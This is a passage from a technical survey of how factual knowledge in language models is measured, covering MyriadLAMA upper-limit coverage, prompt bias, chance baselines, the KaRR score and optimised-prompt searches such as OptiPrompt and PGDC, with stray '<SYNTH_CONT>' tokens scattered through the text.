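| Phi3-mini | 83.8% | 84.2% | 84.4% | 81.1% |
| Phi3-small | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 83.5% |

With same-template examples, all four models had their highest average and their lowest upper limit. Choosing the setting with the highest upper limit for Llama2-7B would mean using examples from any relation, which would lower average coverage by 18 points compared with same-template examples. Similarly, in the refinement experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the upper limit rose while the answers mostly got worse.

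The most likely explanation is that same-template examples make a model's answers more uniform. With fewer different answers about a subject, there is less chance that one of them is right. Zhao and colleagues also found that about 10% of the knowledge they elicited appeared only without examples. Some of these correct answers may reflect facts that the examples obscured, and others may be guesses that the examples prevented, but the upper limit counts both the same way.

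### What counts as a correct answer

Zhao and colleagues picked the best template for each relation on the same facts they used to score it, which tends to inflate its measured accuracy. If a hundred templates each had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors, the best would score about 55% by luck on 600 pairs, roughly the number in an average relation. Real templates differ widely in quality and fail on many of the same facts, so the inflation is probably smaller than that.

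The subjects' names make a bigger difference. According to a footnote, the maximum uses whichever of the subject's names works best for each fact, so each fact gets several attempts and the result is higher than maximum coverage in the usual sense. A separate table in the preprint scores the templates one by one, and there the best template for each relation gives BERT-wwm 37.0%, against 45.0% in the coverage table. Picking names probably accounts for most of these 8 points. It also makes the gap to the upper limit look smaller, at 21 points instead of 29. But the upper limit benefits from the choice of name too, so the published gap of 21 points is a fairer measure of what the choice of template adds.

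Overall, the subject's name affects accuracy less than the template does. BERT-wwm's accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 18.8% when Zhao and colleagues varied only the subject's name, and from 0.2% to 37.0% when they varied only the template.

MyriadLAMA also accepts more answers than LAMA does. Zhao and colleagues added more correct objects from T-REx, a collection of Wikidata facts matched to Wikipedia text, and alternative names for objects. A model can now answer "guitar" or "piano" for John Lennon's instrument, and "UK" or "Britain" for his country of birth. On average, a prompt has about 3.3 acceptable answers. This removes many unfair misses like the one for "Paris is located in", but it also makes guessing easier. A model that always answers "guitar" gets full credit for Lennon's instrument, even if it hasn't learned that he also played the piano. The rates are therefore shares of 24,643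 subject-relation pairs rather than of the benchmark's 34,048 knowledge triples.

For Llama and Phi, an answer counts as correct if an accepted object appears anywhere in the output, after word forms such as "guitar" and "guitars" are matched. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because the models often add other words. But outputs that don't answer the question can also count as correct. One of the preprint's sample facts has the subject "Army National Guard" and the answer "National Guard", so a model that only repeated the subject would be marked correct. So would a model that listed several cities, if any of them was right.

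The rule matters most for Llama3-8B without examples, which gave a one-word answer only 16% of the time, but long outputs are probably not the main reason for its upper limit of 87.6%. With examples from any relation, it gave one-word answers 81% of the time and its upper limit rose to 88.7%, although the examples could have added enough real hits to hide a loss of accidental ones. Long outputs also don't explain why same-template examples lower the upper limit. Phi3-small already gave one-word answers 89% of the time without examples, and its upper limit still fell by 3 points.

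Requiring an exact match would cause a different problem. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng tested five small models from 2025 and found that rewording a request alone can make a model answer in conversational prose when the task calls for a bare label. An exact-match rule would mark such an answer wrong even if it contained the right label, which would exaggerate the differences in what templates retrieve.

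Running the same count on wrong answers would be a useful check. For each pair, a researcher could pick a plausible wrong object, such as China for the country whose capital is Tokyo, and see how often at least one of the 263 or so prompts produces it. If this almost never happened, an upper limit of 86% would be much stronger evidence of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues report no such count, but the multiple-choice experiments in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* suggest that it could be informative. When every option was scored using its best paraphrase, the wrong options gained about as much as the correct ones. For a model with a billion parameters on an easy science test in English, the average log-likelihood rose by 1.79 for wrong options and by 1.50 for correct ones, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

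### High coverage with almost no agreement

Llama3-8B without examples had an upper limit of 87.6% and a consistency score of only 2.4%. From these figures, the model seems able to get most facts right but rarely gives the same answer twice, which would look a lot like guessing.

But the consistency score is too low to measure agreement about facts. The model's average coverage was 34.3%. If it got that share of prompts right for every subject, both prompts in a pair would be right about 12% of the time (0.343 squared), and more often if some subjects were easier than others. So two prompts were both right nearly five times as often as their outputs matched. The matching rule explains much of this gap. An output counts as correct if it contains the answer, but two outputs count as consistent only if one contains the whole of the other, so two long sentences that both name Tokyo usually count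 as a disagreement.

Answer length can't be the only cause of the low consistency, because Llama3-8B gave one-word answers 92% of the time with same-template examples. Its average accuracy of 72.7% means that both prompts were right in at least 52% of pairings, yet the consistency score was only 40%. In the other pairings where both were right, the prompts probably produced different acceptable answers, such as "guitar" and "piano". A low consistency score is therefore poor evidence that a model was guessing, and could mean that it knows several correct answers.

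### Later uses of the benchmark

Some later work uses MyriadLAMA only to find questions that a model can already answer. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) sampled 1,000 prompts that each of seven models answered correctly. They adjusted the activity of individual neurons, the small computing units inside the model, and recorded how the probability of the correct word changed. A prompt needed only one correct answer to be included. This matters less than it would for a coverage rate, which estimates how many facts a model has stored, because they were studying how neurons affect an answer.

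Guo, Zhao and Yoshinaga, in *Rephrasing to Remember* (March 2026), tested how often a model can recover the right answer from several paraphrases without an answer key, which is closer to the upper limit. They drew five sets of five paraphrases for each of 200 MyriadLAMA questions. At each step of writing an answer, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities across the five paraphrases in a set and took the most probable token. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and required an exact match with the expected answer.

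| Paraphrases that were right on their own | Combined answer right |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 4–5% |
| 1 of 5 | 21–36% |
| 2 of 5 | 54–67% |
| 3 of 5 | 80–95% |
| 4 of 5 | 91–99% |
| 5 of 5 | 99–100% |

An upper-limit count would give full credit to every row except the first. But when only one paraphrase worked, averaging recovered the answer in at most about a third of cases. The other correct answers may still reflect real knowledge, because four confident wrong answers can outweigh one correct answer in the average. Even so, a user relying on this method without the answer key would miss most of the facts that an upper limit counts because one paraphrase in five worked. Adding paraphrases helped at first, but brought little further benefit as the number approached eight.

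The results were more mixed when the models wrote their own paraphrases. With five examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 36.5% with the original question alone to 46.0% when Guo and colleagues combined it with up to two paraphrases. The 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 27.0% to 12.5%, because many of its paraphrases were meaningless or copied the examples.

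## Correct answers that come from the template and not from the subject

Some of the correct answers counted in an upper limit come from templates that would have produced the same answer for every subject. Cao and colleagues tested how far BERT's answers depend on the template alone by hiding the subject and looking at what BERT predicted.

### Hiding the subject

Cao and colleagues replaced the subject with a second blank, so that "Steve Jobs was born in ___" became "___ was born in ___", and recorded the probability BERT-large gave to each possible birthplace. The prompt names nobody, so these probabilities can depend only on the template. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test in which BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% for "[X] is affiliated with the ___ religion" with the subject hidden. Researchers use the term "prompt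 bias" for this tendency to favour certain answers whatever the subject is.

Prompt bias matters little unless it persists when the prompt names a subject. In LAMA, a few answers are correct for many of the facts, so BERT could repeat those answers because of a bias or because they are right. Cao and colleagues therefore built WIKI-UNI, a set of about 70,000 Wikidata facts that covers the same 41 relations as LAMA. Within each relation, every object appears equally often. To achieve this, they found the median number of facts per object for each relation, dropped the objects with fewer, and removed facts from the rest until each had the median number.

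The correct answers in the two datasets are distributed very differently, but BERT's answers were not:

| BERT-large, manual prompts | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five commonest correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts for which BERT gave one of its five commonest answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

On WIKI-UNI, BERT gave one of its five most frequent answers to 52.2% of the questions in an average relation, but no five answers are correct for more than 7.8% of them. So for at least 44% of the questions, BERT gave one of its frequent answers and was wrong.

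Cao and colleagues also compared how often BERT gave each answer on LAMA and on WIKI-UNI. The correlation was above 0.8 in more than half of the relations for manual prompts, mined prompts and prompts from an automatic search. How often BERT gave each answer on WIKI-UNI also correlated with the probability it assigned that answer when the subject was hidden, at above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. RoBERTa-large, a similar model with a different training procedure, gave similar results, and its accuracy fell from 23.7% on LAMA to 13.6% on WIKI-UNI.

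Cao and colleagues concluded that this kind of retrieval is mainly "guided guessing", in which BERT picks from the answers the template makes likely and the subject influences the choice only moderately. In their view, earlier high scores measured how well the templates' biases happened to fit the answers in LAMA.

The evidence for prompt bias is strong, but BERT may still have learned a good many of the facts. The correlations compare how often BERT gave each answer overall, and would still be high if it had learned one fact in six and gave its most frequent answers for the rest. Its 16.5% accuracy on WIKI-UNI is also about ten times the 1.7% that a single fixed answer per relation could score, so most of its correct answers must have depended on the subject, if only on its name. Part of the drop in accuracy from LAMA to WIKI-UNI may also be because WIKI-UNI's subjects are probably more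 obscure, since its facts come from a random sample of Wikidata and LAMA's come from Wikipedia text.

Examples can raise scores so much partly because they show BERT what type of answer to give, such as a city or a country. Cao and colleagues put ten facts about other subjects in front of each LAMA question, and accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. They then ranked the correct answer only against candidates of the same type, such as other cities. Its rank improved for 33% of questions, worsened for 31% and stayed the same for 35%, so the examples did little to help BERT choose the right answer within a type.

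### Three templates and three languages

Prompt bias affects the three coverage rates very differently. Suppose that of 100 people, 60 are native speakers of French, 25 of English and 15 of German, and that the first template makes the model answer "French" for everyone, the second "English" and the third "German".

The three templates produce 60, 25 and 15 hits, a total of 100 from 300 prompts. Average coverage is therefore 33% and maximum coverage is 60%. Upper-limit coverage is 100%, even though the model used no information about any individual, because every person's language matches one of the three fixed answers.

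If each template always gives the same answer, the upper limit for the pool is the share of questions for which at least one of those answers is correct. A pool whose templates favor different answers therefore does better on this measure than a pool whose templates all favor the same one, even if both are useless.

### How far random guessing can go

Few real templates give everyone the same answer. At the other extreme, suppose each template picks at random from m equally likely candidates, independently of the other templates. One template misses a given fact with probability 1 − 1/m, and all k templates miss it with probability (1 − 1/m)^k. The expected upper limit is therefore

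1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

| Candidate answers (m) | 5 templates | 20 templates | 100 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A high upper limit for a relation such as "continent", which has only about six possible answers, is almost worthless as evidence of what the model knows, because guesses based on the template alone could account for much of it. Such guesses could explain only a small part of a high upper limit for a relation with a thousand equally plausible answers.

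The same problem arises when researchers sample several answers to one question and count it as solved if any answer is right. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of training models to reason, left pure multiple-choice tests out of this kind of count because random guessing inflates it. Requiring every answer to be right makes guessing much less likely to succeed. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser with five options has about a one in ten million chance of getting all ten of ten attempts right. The same guesser has an 89% chance of getting at least one right.

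Guesses are rarely uniform, because models favour common answers. If a share p_a of the facts have answer a, and each template independently gives that answer with probability q_a, the expected upper limit becomes

Σ_a p_a [1 − (1 − q_a)^k]

If three templates each produced random answers for the 100 speakers, with French 60% of the time, English 25% and German 15%, at least one answer would be correct for 76% of the speakers on average. With ten such templates, the figure would be 96%. Three templates that produced each language equally often would reach 70%.

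Real guesses are also correlated, because templates for the same relation share words and the subject's name, and the model learned how to complete all of them from the same text. The correlation is strongest between paraphrases of one original, as in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. If a hundred templates form five families, and every template in a family produces the same guess, the pool contains only five separate guesses. With a hundred candidates, the expected upper limit then falls from 63% to 5%.

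But correlation can also raise the figure. The three language templates never give the same answer, and they reach 100% where three independent guessers would reach 70% or 76%. A real pool can therefore score above or below what the formula for independent guessing predicts, depending on whether its templates tend to give different wrong answers or repeat the same ones.

### The best of several guessers

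Luck also inflates maximum coverage. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposed comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers instead of with a single random guesser.

For n questions with m options each, the number that one guesser gets right follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1/m. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer right. The best of t independent guessers gets k or fewer right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)^t. Its expected accuracy is therefore

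(1/n) Σ_k k [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t]

On 100 questions with two options each, a single guesser scores 50% on average, while the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. Luck raises the best score much less on larger tests. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 choices of examples for the prompt. The best choice beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the expected score of the best random guesser. They had chosen a difficult setting with heavily compressed models. When they reanalysed results from Mizrahi and colleagues on a set of harder tasks, with ten paraphrased instructions per task, only 3.3% of the results above ordinary chance failed to beat the best random guesser's expected score.

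This kind of luck raises the upper limit much more. Suppose a relation has 600 facts and 100 candidate answers, and the model guesses at random with each of 100 templates. Average coverage would be 1% and the best template would score about 2%, but the upper limit would be 63%. The upper limit is so much higher because it includes every fact guessed correctly with any template, while a single template would need many lucky guesses to score well over 600 facts.

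The baseline assumes that the guessers are independent, and Yauney and Mimno leave the effect of dependence to later work. Templates that make similar guesses are equivalent to fewer than t independent guessers, so the baseline is probably too strict for them. The baseline also assumes uniform guessing, which is a bigger problem for fact-retrieval tests. The best of three uniform guessers would get about 37% of the 100 speakers right on average, so the template that always answers "French" would easily pass with 60%. A better baseline for this kind of bias is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

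### Putting a number on prompt bias

Zhao and colleagues measure a template's bias from the probabilities it gives when the subject slot holds something meaningless. They averaged the results for "N/A", a question mark and an empty slot, then calculated

bias level = 1 − H/H_max

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when they are spread out. H_max is its value when every candidate is equally likely. The bias level is 0 if the template makes every candidate equally likely and 1 if it always gives the same answer. A template that gives French a probability of 80% and English and German 10% each has a bias level of about 0.42.

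In one of their examples, the relation "instance of", the probability of "science" averaged 8.3% across all the relation's templates but was 52.8% under the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements". A correct answer of "science" from that template is therefore weak evidence that the model knows anything about the subject.

To measure the bias of a whole pool, Zhao and colleagues average the templates' probabilities before applying the formula. The result can never be higher than the average bias level of the individual templates, because averaging evens out their preferences. This makes sense for a method that averages the templates' predictions, but it is misleading for the upper limit, which counts every question that any template gets right, so the correct answers produced by opposite biases add up. For example, the three language templates each have a bias level of 1, but their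 average gives each language a probability of one third. The pool therefore has a bias level of 0, even though prompt bias produced its entire upper limit of 100%.

*Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) also uses entropy with the subject hidden. Xu and colleagues use a similar measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to calculate how far a template's probabilities are from an even spread.

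### Bias can also hide knowledge

Xu and colleagues measured how much of a template's score comes from the answer it most favours regardless of subject. With the manual prompts on BERT-base, always giving that answer was correct for 5.2% of LAMA facts, while BERT's normal answers were correct for 37.1%. On WIKI-UNI, the figures were 1.1% and 20.0%. The top answer therefore accounts for only a small part of these scores, though the template's second- and third-ranked answers may add to it.

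They also tried to remove the bias. They ran each prompt with and without its subject, subtracted the second internal representation from the first, and let the model choose an answer from what was left:

| Manual prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, LAMA | 37.1% | 32.4% |
| BERT-base, WIKI-UNI | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, LAMA | 51.9% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, WIKI-UNI | 27.5% | 31.9% |

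The subtraction corrected some of BERT-base's errors. Its answer for the position of the ice hockey player Vladislav Tretiak changed from "midfielder" to "goaltender", and its answer for the developer of iChat changed from "Intel" to "Apple". Xu and colleagues argue from results like these that prompt bias can make a model answer incorrectly about facts it has stored, and that language models could still serve as knowledge bases if researchers corrected for this bias.

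This is a good reply to the claim that BERT is mostly guessing, but the rise on WIKI-UNI doesn't prove that the subtraction uncovered stored facts. Weakening a preference for common answers should help on a dataset where all answers are equally common and hurt on one where they aren't. The same change would also help a model that guessed birthplaces from the sound of people's names. The score itself is stronger evidence than the rise, because BERT-base got 24.2% right on WIKI-UNI after the correction, far more than any fixed answer could.

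### Guesses from the subject's name

Hiding the subject exposes guesses based on the template, but not guesses based on the subject's name. To test for guesses based on the name, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, asked GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models about people who don't exist. They took the names from a name generator, so the models could not have learned any facts about these people.

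Models can give consistent answers even about invented people. Saynova and colleagues called an answer confident if it was among a model's top three for at least five paraphrases. For Llama 2 7B, they collected 8,414 confident prompt-and-answer pairs about invented people, each traceable to one kind of cue, such as a Korean-sounding name or a bias in the template. Agreement across templates therefore doesn't rule out guessing, because every template contains the same name and several may share a bias.

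Guesses like these also occur among correct answers about real subjects. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right and that researchers often use to study where models store facts. They judged that the model probably relied on superficial cues for 510 of them, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for it to have memorised. These estimates are based on filters and Wikipedia page views, so the model may have stored some of these facts.

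Some evidence suggests that recall and guessing work differently inside the model. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's internal states and restores them one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The middle layers were important for facts the models had probably memorised, as earlier studies had found, while later layers at the end of the prompt were critical for guesses and answers based on cues.

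Even a careful test of whether a model has stored a fact may count a correct guess as a stored fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) asks models to complete a fact in its original context, and acknowledges that a model can sometimes do this by guessing from other facts it has stored.

### KaRR: comparing an answer with chance

A different approach is to ask whether the subject and relation make the correct answer more likely than it would otherwise be. Dong, Xu and colleagues, in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023), proposed a score of this kind called KaRR, short for Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio. For a subject s, relation r and correct object o, it combines two ratios:

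relation ratio = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)

subject ratio = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)

KaRR = √(relation ratio × subject ratio)

For Shakespeare's occupation, P(o | s, r) is the probability of "playwright" after prompts such as "William Shakespeare worked as a". P(o | s) is its probability after prompts that name Shakespeare but use a different relation, such as "Shakespeare married a". P(o | r) is its probability after prompts about someone else's occupation, such as Thomas Edison's. Each probability combines several templates and alternative names, such as "dramatist" for "playwright" and "Swan of Avon" for Shakespeare.

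Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its KaRR is above 22, and a model's score is the percentage of facts that pass. On 10,691 facts covering 600 relations, most of the 20 models scored between 3 and 20. GPT2-XL scored 12.3, and the 175-billion-parameter OPT scored highest at 23.1. Training on instructions had mixed effects. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 13.9, while of two models derived from it, Alpaca scored 8.2 and Vicuna scored 19.5.

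They also ran a version of the check on wrong answers that upper-limit studies lack. For 14 relations, they replaced the correct objects with wrong ones that GPT2-XL tended to predict when the prompt had no subject, then counted how many of these false facts each method accepted as known. The rates for true facts below follow from the differences that they report:

| Method | True facts accepted | False facts accepted |
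|---|---|---|
| Object is the top prediction | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Object is among the top ten | 17.0% | 64.3% |
| Average probability over several prompts | 7.5% | 0% |
| KaRR | 16.9% | 1.9% |

Accepting any object in the top ten credited the objects that the template makes most likely far more than the true ones. KaRR accepted about as many true facts and few false ones. Averaging the probabilities over prompts accepted no false facts, but fewer than half as many true ones.

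KaRR also agreed better with human judgement. Three people wrote 4,140 prompts about 410 facts, and three others judged GPT2-XL's answers. The rank correlation with their ratings (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.43 for KaRR, 0.32 for the average over prompts and 0.17 for the top prediction. The raters agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.4), so their ratings are an imperfect standard. Dong and colleagues also report that KaRR found 95% of the facts that GPT2-XL did not consistently know, but calling every fact unknown would have found all of them.

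The threshold is harder to justify. Dong and colleagues chose 22 so that the share of facts GPT2-XL appeared to know matched human judgements on a sample of 200. They then applied it to all 20 models, but the same ratio may mean something different in a model that spreads its probabilities differently.

KaRR is the square root of the product of the two ratios, so a large ratio can make up for a small one. Suppose a template gives "French" a probability of 0.6 for everyone. The subject ratio is 1, which correctly shows that naming the person made no difference. But if "French" has a probability of only 0.001 when the relation is unspecified, the relation ratio is 600. KaRR is then √600, or about 24.5, and the fact counts as known. KaRR can also miss a fact the model knows when the answer is common, because the subject ratio stays low even if the model is nearly certain. A model that raises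 "French" from 0.6 to 0.95 for a real French speaker has a subject ratio of only about 1.6.

The first problem seems to occur in practice, judging by the published figures. For WizardLM, another model derived from LLaMA, Dong and colleagues report an overall score of 16.9, but only 1.1 for the subject ratio alone and 50.2 for the relation ratio. If all three scores use the same threshold, more than nine in ten of the facts that passed had a subject ratio below 22. This doesn't show that WizardLM was guessing, but its score would be much lower under a stricter rule that required both ratios to be high.

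KaRR also requires many runs per fact and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It covers only simple facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object.

### Correcting a pooled score for chance

More recent tests often correct for guessing in a simpler way that needs only the answers. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, rescales accuracy a on questions with K options as

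(a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Random guessing then scores 0 on average and a perfect model scores 1. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rescales agreement between a model's answers and its own later judgements in the same way. Other schemes penalise wrong answers directly. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared six ways of scoring multiple-choice tests, including some that penalise guessing, on 31 models. It found that many of these methods changed the models' ranking more than rewording the instructions did.

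The *MuseBench* formula allows for one guess per question, so applying it unchanged to an upper limit would correct for far too little. The baseline has to be the chance that the whole pool scores a hit by guessing, which can be written g. If a model always gets at least one hit on the facts it knows and scores a hit on the rest at rate g, the share it knows is

(upper limit − g) / (1 − g)

As an example, a hundred templates might give an upper limit of 80%, with independent and uniform guesses on unknown facts. With 1,000 candidate answers, g (the chance that at least one guess is correct) is 10% and the corrected figure is 78%. With 100 candidates, g is 63% and the corrected figure is 45%. Correcting for only a single guess in the second case, with a baseline of 1%, would leave the figure at almost 80%.

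It is hard to estimate g when guesses are biased and correlated. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on biographies and compared their scores with the best score possible without any knowledge of the individuals. A model that beats this baseline must have learned something about particular people. The same idea could be applied to an upper limit by allowing each template a different fixed answer. With k templates, g would then be the combined share of the k most common answers. This is a safe baseline, but with a hundred templates it would be close to 100% for many relations, and almost no conclusion could be drawn.

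A shuffled answer key would probably give a more useful estimate. A researcher could keep all the answers a model gave about one person, score them against the native language of another person chosen at random, and repeat this for everyone. This would preserve the templates' biases and the correlations between them, but remove the link between the answers and the subject. For the three language templates, the shuffled upper limit would still be 100%, so none of it would count as knowledge. Correct guesses based on names would still be counted as knowledge unless the researcher swapped answers only between people with similar names.

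Withholding information is still a practical way to see how much of a recent model's score comes from guessing. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) asked six frontier models questions about a collection of documents without showing them the documents, and told them to guess if unsure. Random guessing would have answered about 3% of the questions correctly, nearly all of them questions with two possible answers. The models got more than half of the two-option questions right, so they knew some of the answers from training.

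## Prompts found by search, and whether they bring the answer with them

A model can store a fact that none of the templates in a pool brings out. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, deliberately created this situation by training two copies of a small model on invented countries and their capitals. The first copy was trained on plain statements like "The capital of A is B". The second was trained on five versions of each fact, including questions and dialogue. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals, all as statements. When tested with the same kind of statement, both got more than 99% right. When tested with "- Capital of X:", a form that was in neither copy's training text, the first copy got none right and the second got 97.7%.

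The first copy had clearly stored the capitals, which is a good reason to search for prompts that work instead of relying on a fixed pool. But researchers guide these searches with correct answers, so the prompt they find may supply some of the information the model is supposed to provide.

### Prompts made of vectors

AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for a sequence of words to put after the subject. Using about 1,000 training facts per relation, it repeatedly replaces one word with another that should make the correct objects more probable. The resulting prompts are often unreadable. For "position held", it found "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___".

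Zhong and colleagues dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. BERT-base converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers before processing it, so a search can adjust those numbers directly. Their method, OptiPrompt, puts a few adjustable vectors around the blank, in the simplest version like this:

[X] [V₁] [V₂] … [V₅] ___

OptiPrompt keeps the model's parameters fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the vectors V. It minimises the average of −log P(o | s, V) over the training facts, where P(o | s, V) is the probability of the correct object o, given the subject s and the vectors V. Each relation has 800 training facts and another 200 for choosing settings, none of which appear in LAMA. The best version of OptiPrompt starts from the vectors of the words in the manual prompt.

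OptiPrompt still uses one prompt per relation, so its score is a form of maximum coverage with an almost unlimited pool. It reached 48.6% on LAMA with BERT-base, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt and 31.1% for the manual prompts. On the subset without helpful names, it scored 38.4%, compared with 31.3% for AutoPrompt. On the two capital-city relations, however, it averaged 59.6%, below the manual prompts' 68.0%.

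### How a prompt learns the distribution of answers

Facts about some subjects can help to predict facts about others, though earlier researchers had assumed they couldn't. Dante's birthplace alone tells you nothing about John Donne's, but a large set of birthplaces shows which cities are common answers, and the search can build this into the prompt.

Suppose the vectors made BERT ignore the subject and give each answer a a fixed probability q_a. If a share p_a of the training facts have that answer, the average loss is

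−Σ_a p_a log q_a

This is lowest when q_a = p_a for every answer. For the earlier group of 100 speakers, the search would therefore push the probabilities towards 60% for French, 25% for English and 15% for German. BERT would then answer "French" every time, because it outputs the most probable word.

A prompt can also encode links between words in the subject's name and the answer. Zhong and colleagues tested how well patterns in the training facts predict answers, using two simple classifiers and no language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3% on LAMA. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also used the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6%. It reached 59.6% on "member of", apparently because organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA, and 62.0% on "manufacturer", where a name like "Chevrolet Impala" is a strong clue.

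### Searching for facts in a random model

To see whether prompts exploit these patterns in practice, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers and searched for prompts again. A random model has learned nothing from text, so any success beyond luck must come from the facts used in the search. They also fine-tuned both models, which means adjusting the model's own parameters on the same facts. These scores are for a slightly smaller set of test facts:

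| BERT-base | Trained model | Random parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | 30.6% | not tested |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 51.9% | 19.8% |

OptiPrompt got a fifth of the facts right on a random model, which contained no facts. Nearly all of these correct answers came from repeating the most common answer. For "continent", it scored 72.3% on the random model by answering "Antarctica", while the manual prompt scored only 25.4% on the trained model. But for "languages spoken", it scored 25.3%, of which the most common answer accounted for only 7.3 points. The prompt somehow made the random model answer "English" for some people and "French" for others.

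AutoPrompt's score of zero doesn't show that its prompts contain nothing learned from the training facts, because it is hard to find a working prompt for a random model, especially if the prompt has to consist of words. On the trained model, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time in six relations, including "bishop" for every person in "position held". Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that contained proper nouns or the correct answers.

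In a second control, Zhong and colleagues randomised BERT's word vectors and left the rest of the model unchanged. OptiPrompt then scored 42.8% on "applies to jurisdiction". The most common answer accounts for only 8 points of that score. Many of the other correct answers may have come from copying part of the subject, as in "Governor of Tasmania", where the answer is Tasmania.

These results mean that an optimised prompt's score is not a lower bound on what BERT knows. Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would give too low an estimate, because BERT may know some of the facts that the random model got right. The correction for chance from the previous section gives an estimate of about 39%, assuming that BERT always answers correctly when it knows a fact and otherwise guesses as well as the random model. But a trained model probably guesses better than a random one, so 39% could be too high.

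The control is more useful for comparing models. With OptiPrompt, BERT-large scored 52.7%, about 2 points more than BERT-base, but when both models had random parameters, BERT-large scored slightly less than BERT-base, at 19.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that BERT-large may therefore store 1% or 2% more of the facts than BERT-base.

### Gains on guessable and hard facts

Splitting the facts into guessable and hard ones, which earlier cast doubt on the prompts of Jiang and colleagues, is another way to judge the search methods. A fact is guessable if at least one of three control models could predict it from the training facts.

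| Prompts | All facts | Guessable | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 11 points over the manual prompts overall but only 2.4 on the hard facts. OptiPrompt gained almost 9 on the hard facts, which is the best evidence that it brings out more of what BERT has stored. It made this gain even though its bias towards common answers should have lowered its score on the hard facts, since most facts with those answers are in the guessable group. On musical instruments, for example, OptiPrompt raised the overall score from 7.6% to 23.6% but lowered the hard-fact score from 7.5% to 1.4%.

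However, "hard" only means that three particular models failed to predict the fact. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other ways to predict these facts from the training data. OptiPrompt may have found some, because it could combine the training facts with everything BERT had learned about language.

### A separate prompt for each fact

OptiPrompt has to find one prompt that suits every subject. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, searched for a separate prompt for each fact. They start from the probability that a model gives the correct answer to a particular wording, and set a threshold ε of more than 0.5. They then divide facts into three groups:

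- prompt-agnostic knowledge, where the probability is above ε for every wording
- prompt-sensitive knowledge, where it is above ε for some wordings only
- unanswerable knowledge, where it is below ε for every wording.

The "knowledge boundary" encloses the prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts. The share of facts inside it is upper-limit coverage for a pool containing every possible wording of each question. Nobody can test such a pool, so Yin and colleagues search for the best wording with an algorithm called PGDC, short for projected gradient descent with constraints:

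1. Convert the original question into vectors, one for each token.
2. Run the model and calculate a loss, Φ = L + λ₁R + λ₂δ.
3. Move the vectors a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If a vector is now close enough to that of a real token, replace it with that token's vector.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 25 rounds in all.

L is the negative log probability of the correct answer, taken at the position in the output where that answer is most probable, so the model can write other words first. R measures how far the prompt has drifted in meaning from the original question, using the distance between the model's internal representations of the two. δ is the sum of the distances from the vectors to their nearest real tokens. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two constraints.

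Yin and colleagues ran the search from each available paraphrase and counted a fact as inside the boundary if any of the searches succeeded. They compared the resulting count with upper limits from the unaltered paraphrases, with and without four example facts in the prompt. The facts came from the datasets of Elazar and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues. They also tried to elicit false statements, such as "Adobe created IBM Connections."

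| Model and facts | Any paraphrase | Any paraphrase, with examples | PGDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, true (Elazar) | 54.8% | 67.0% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, true (Dong) | 50.0% | 50.8% | 69.8% |
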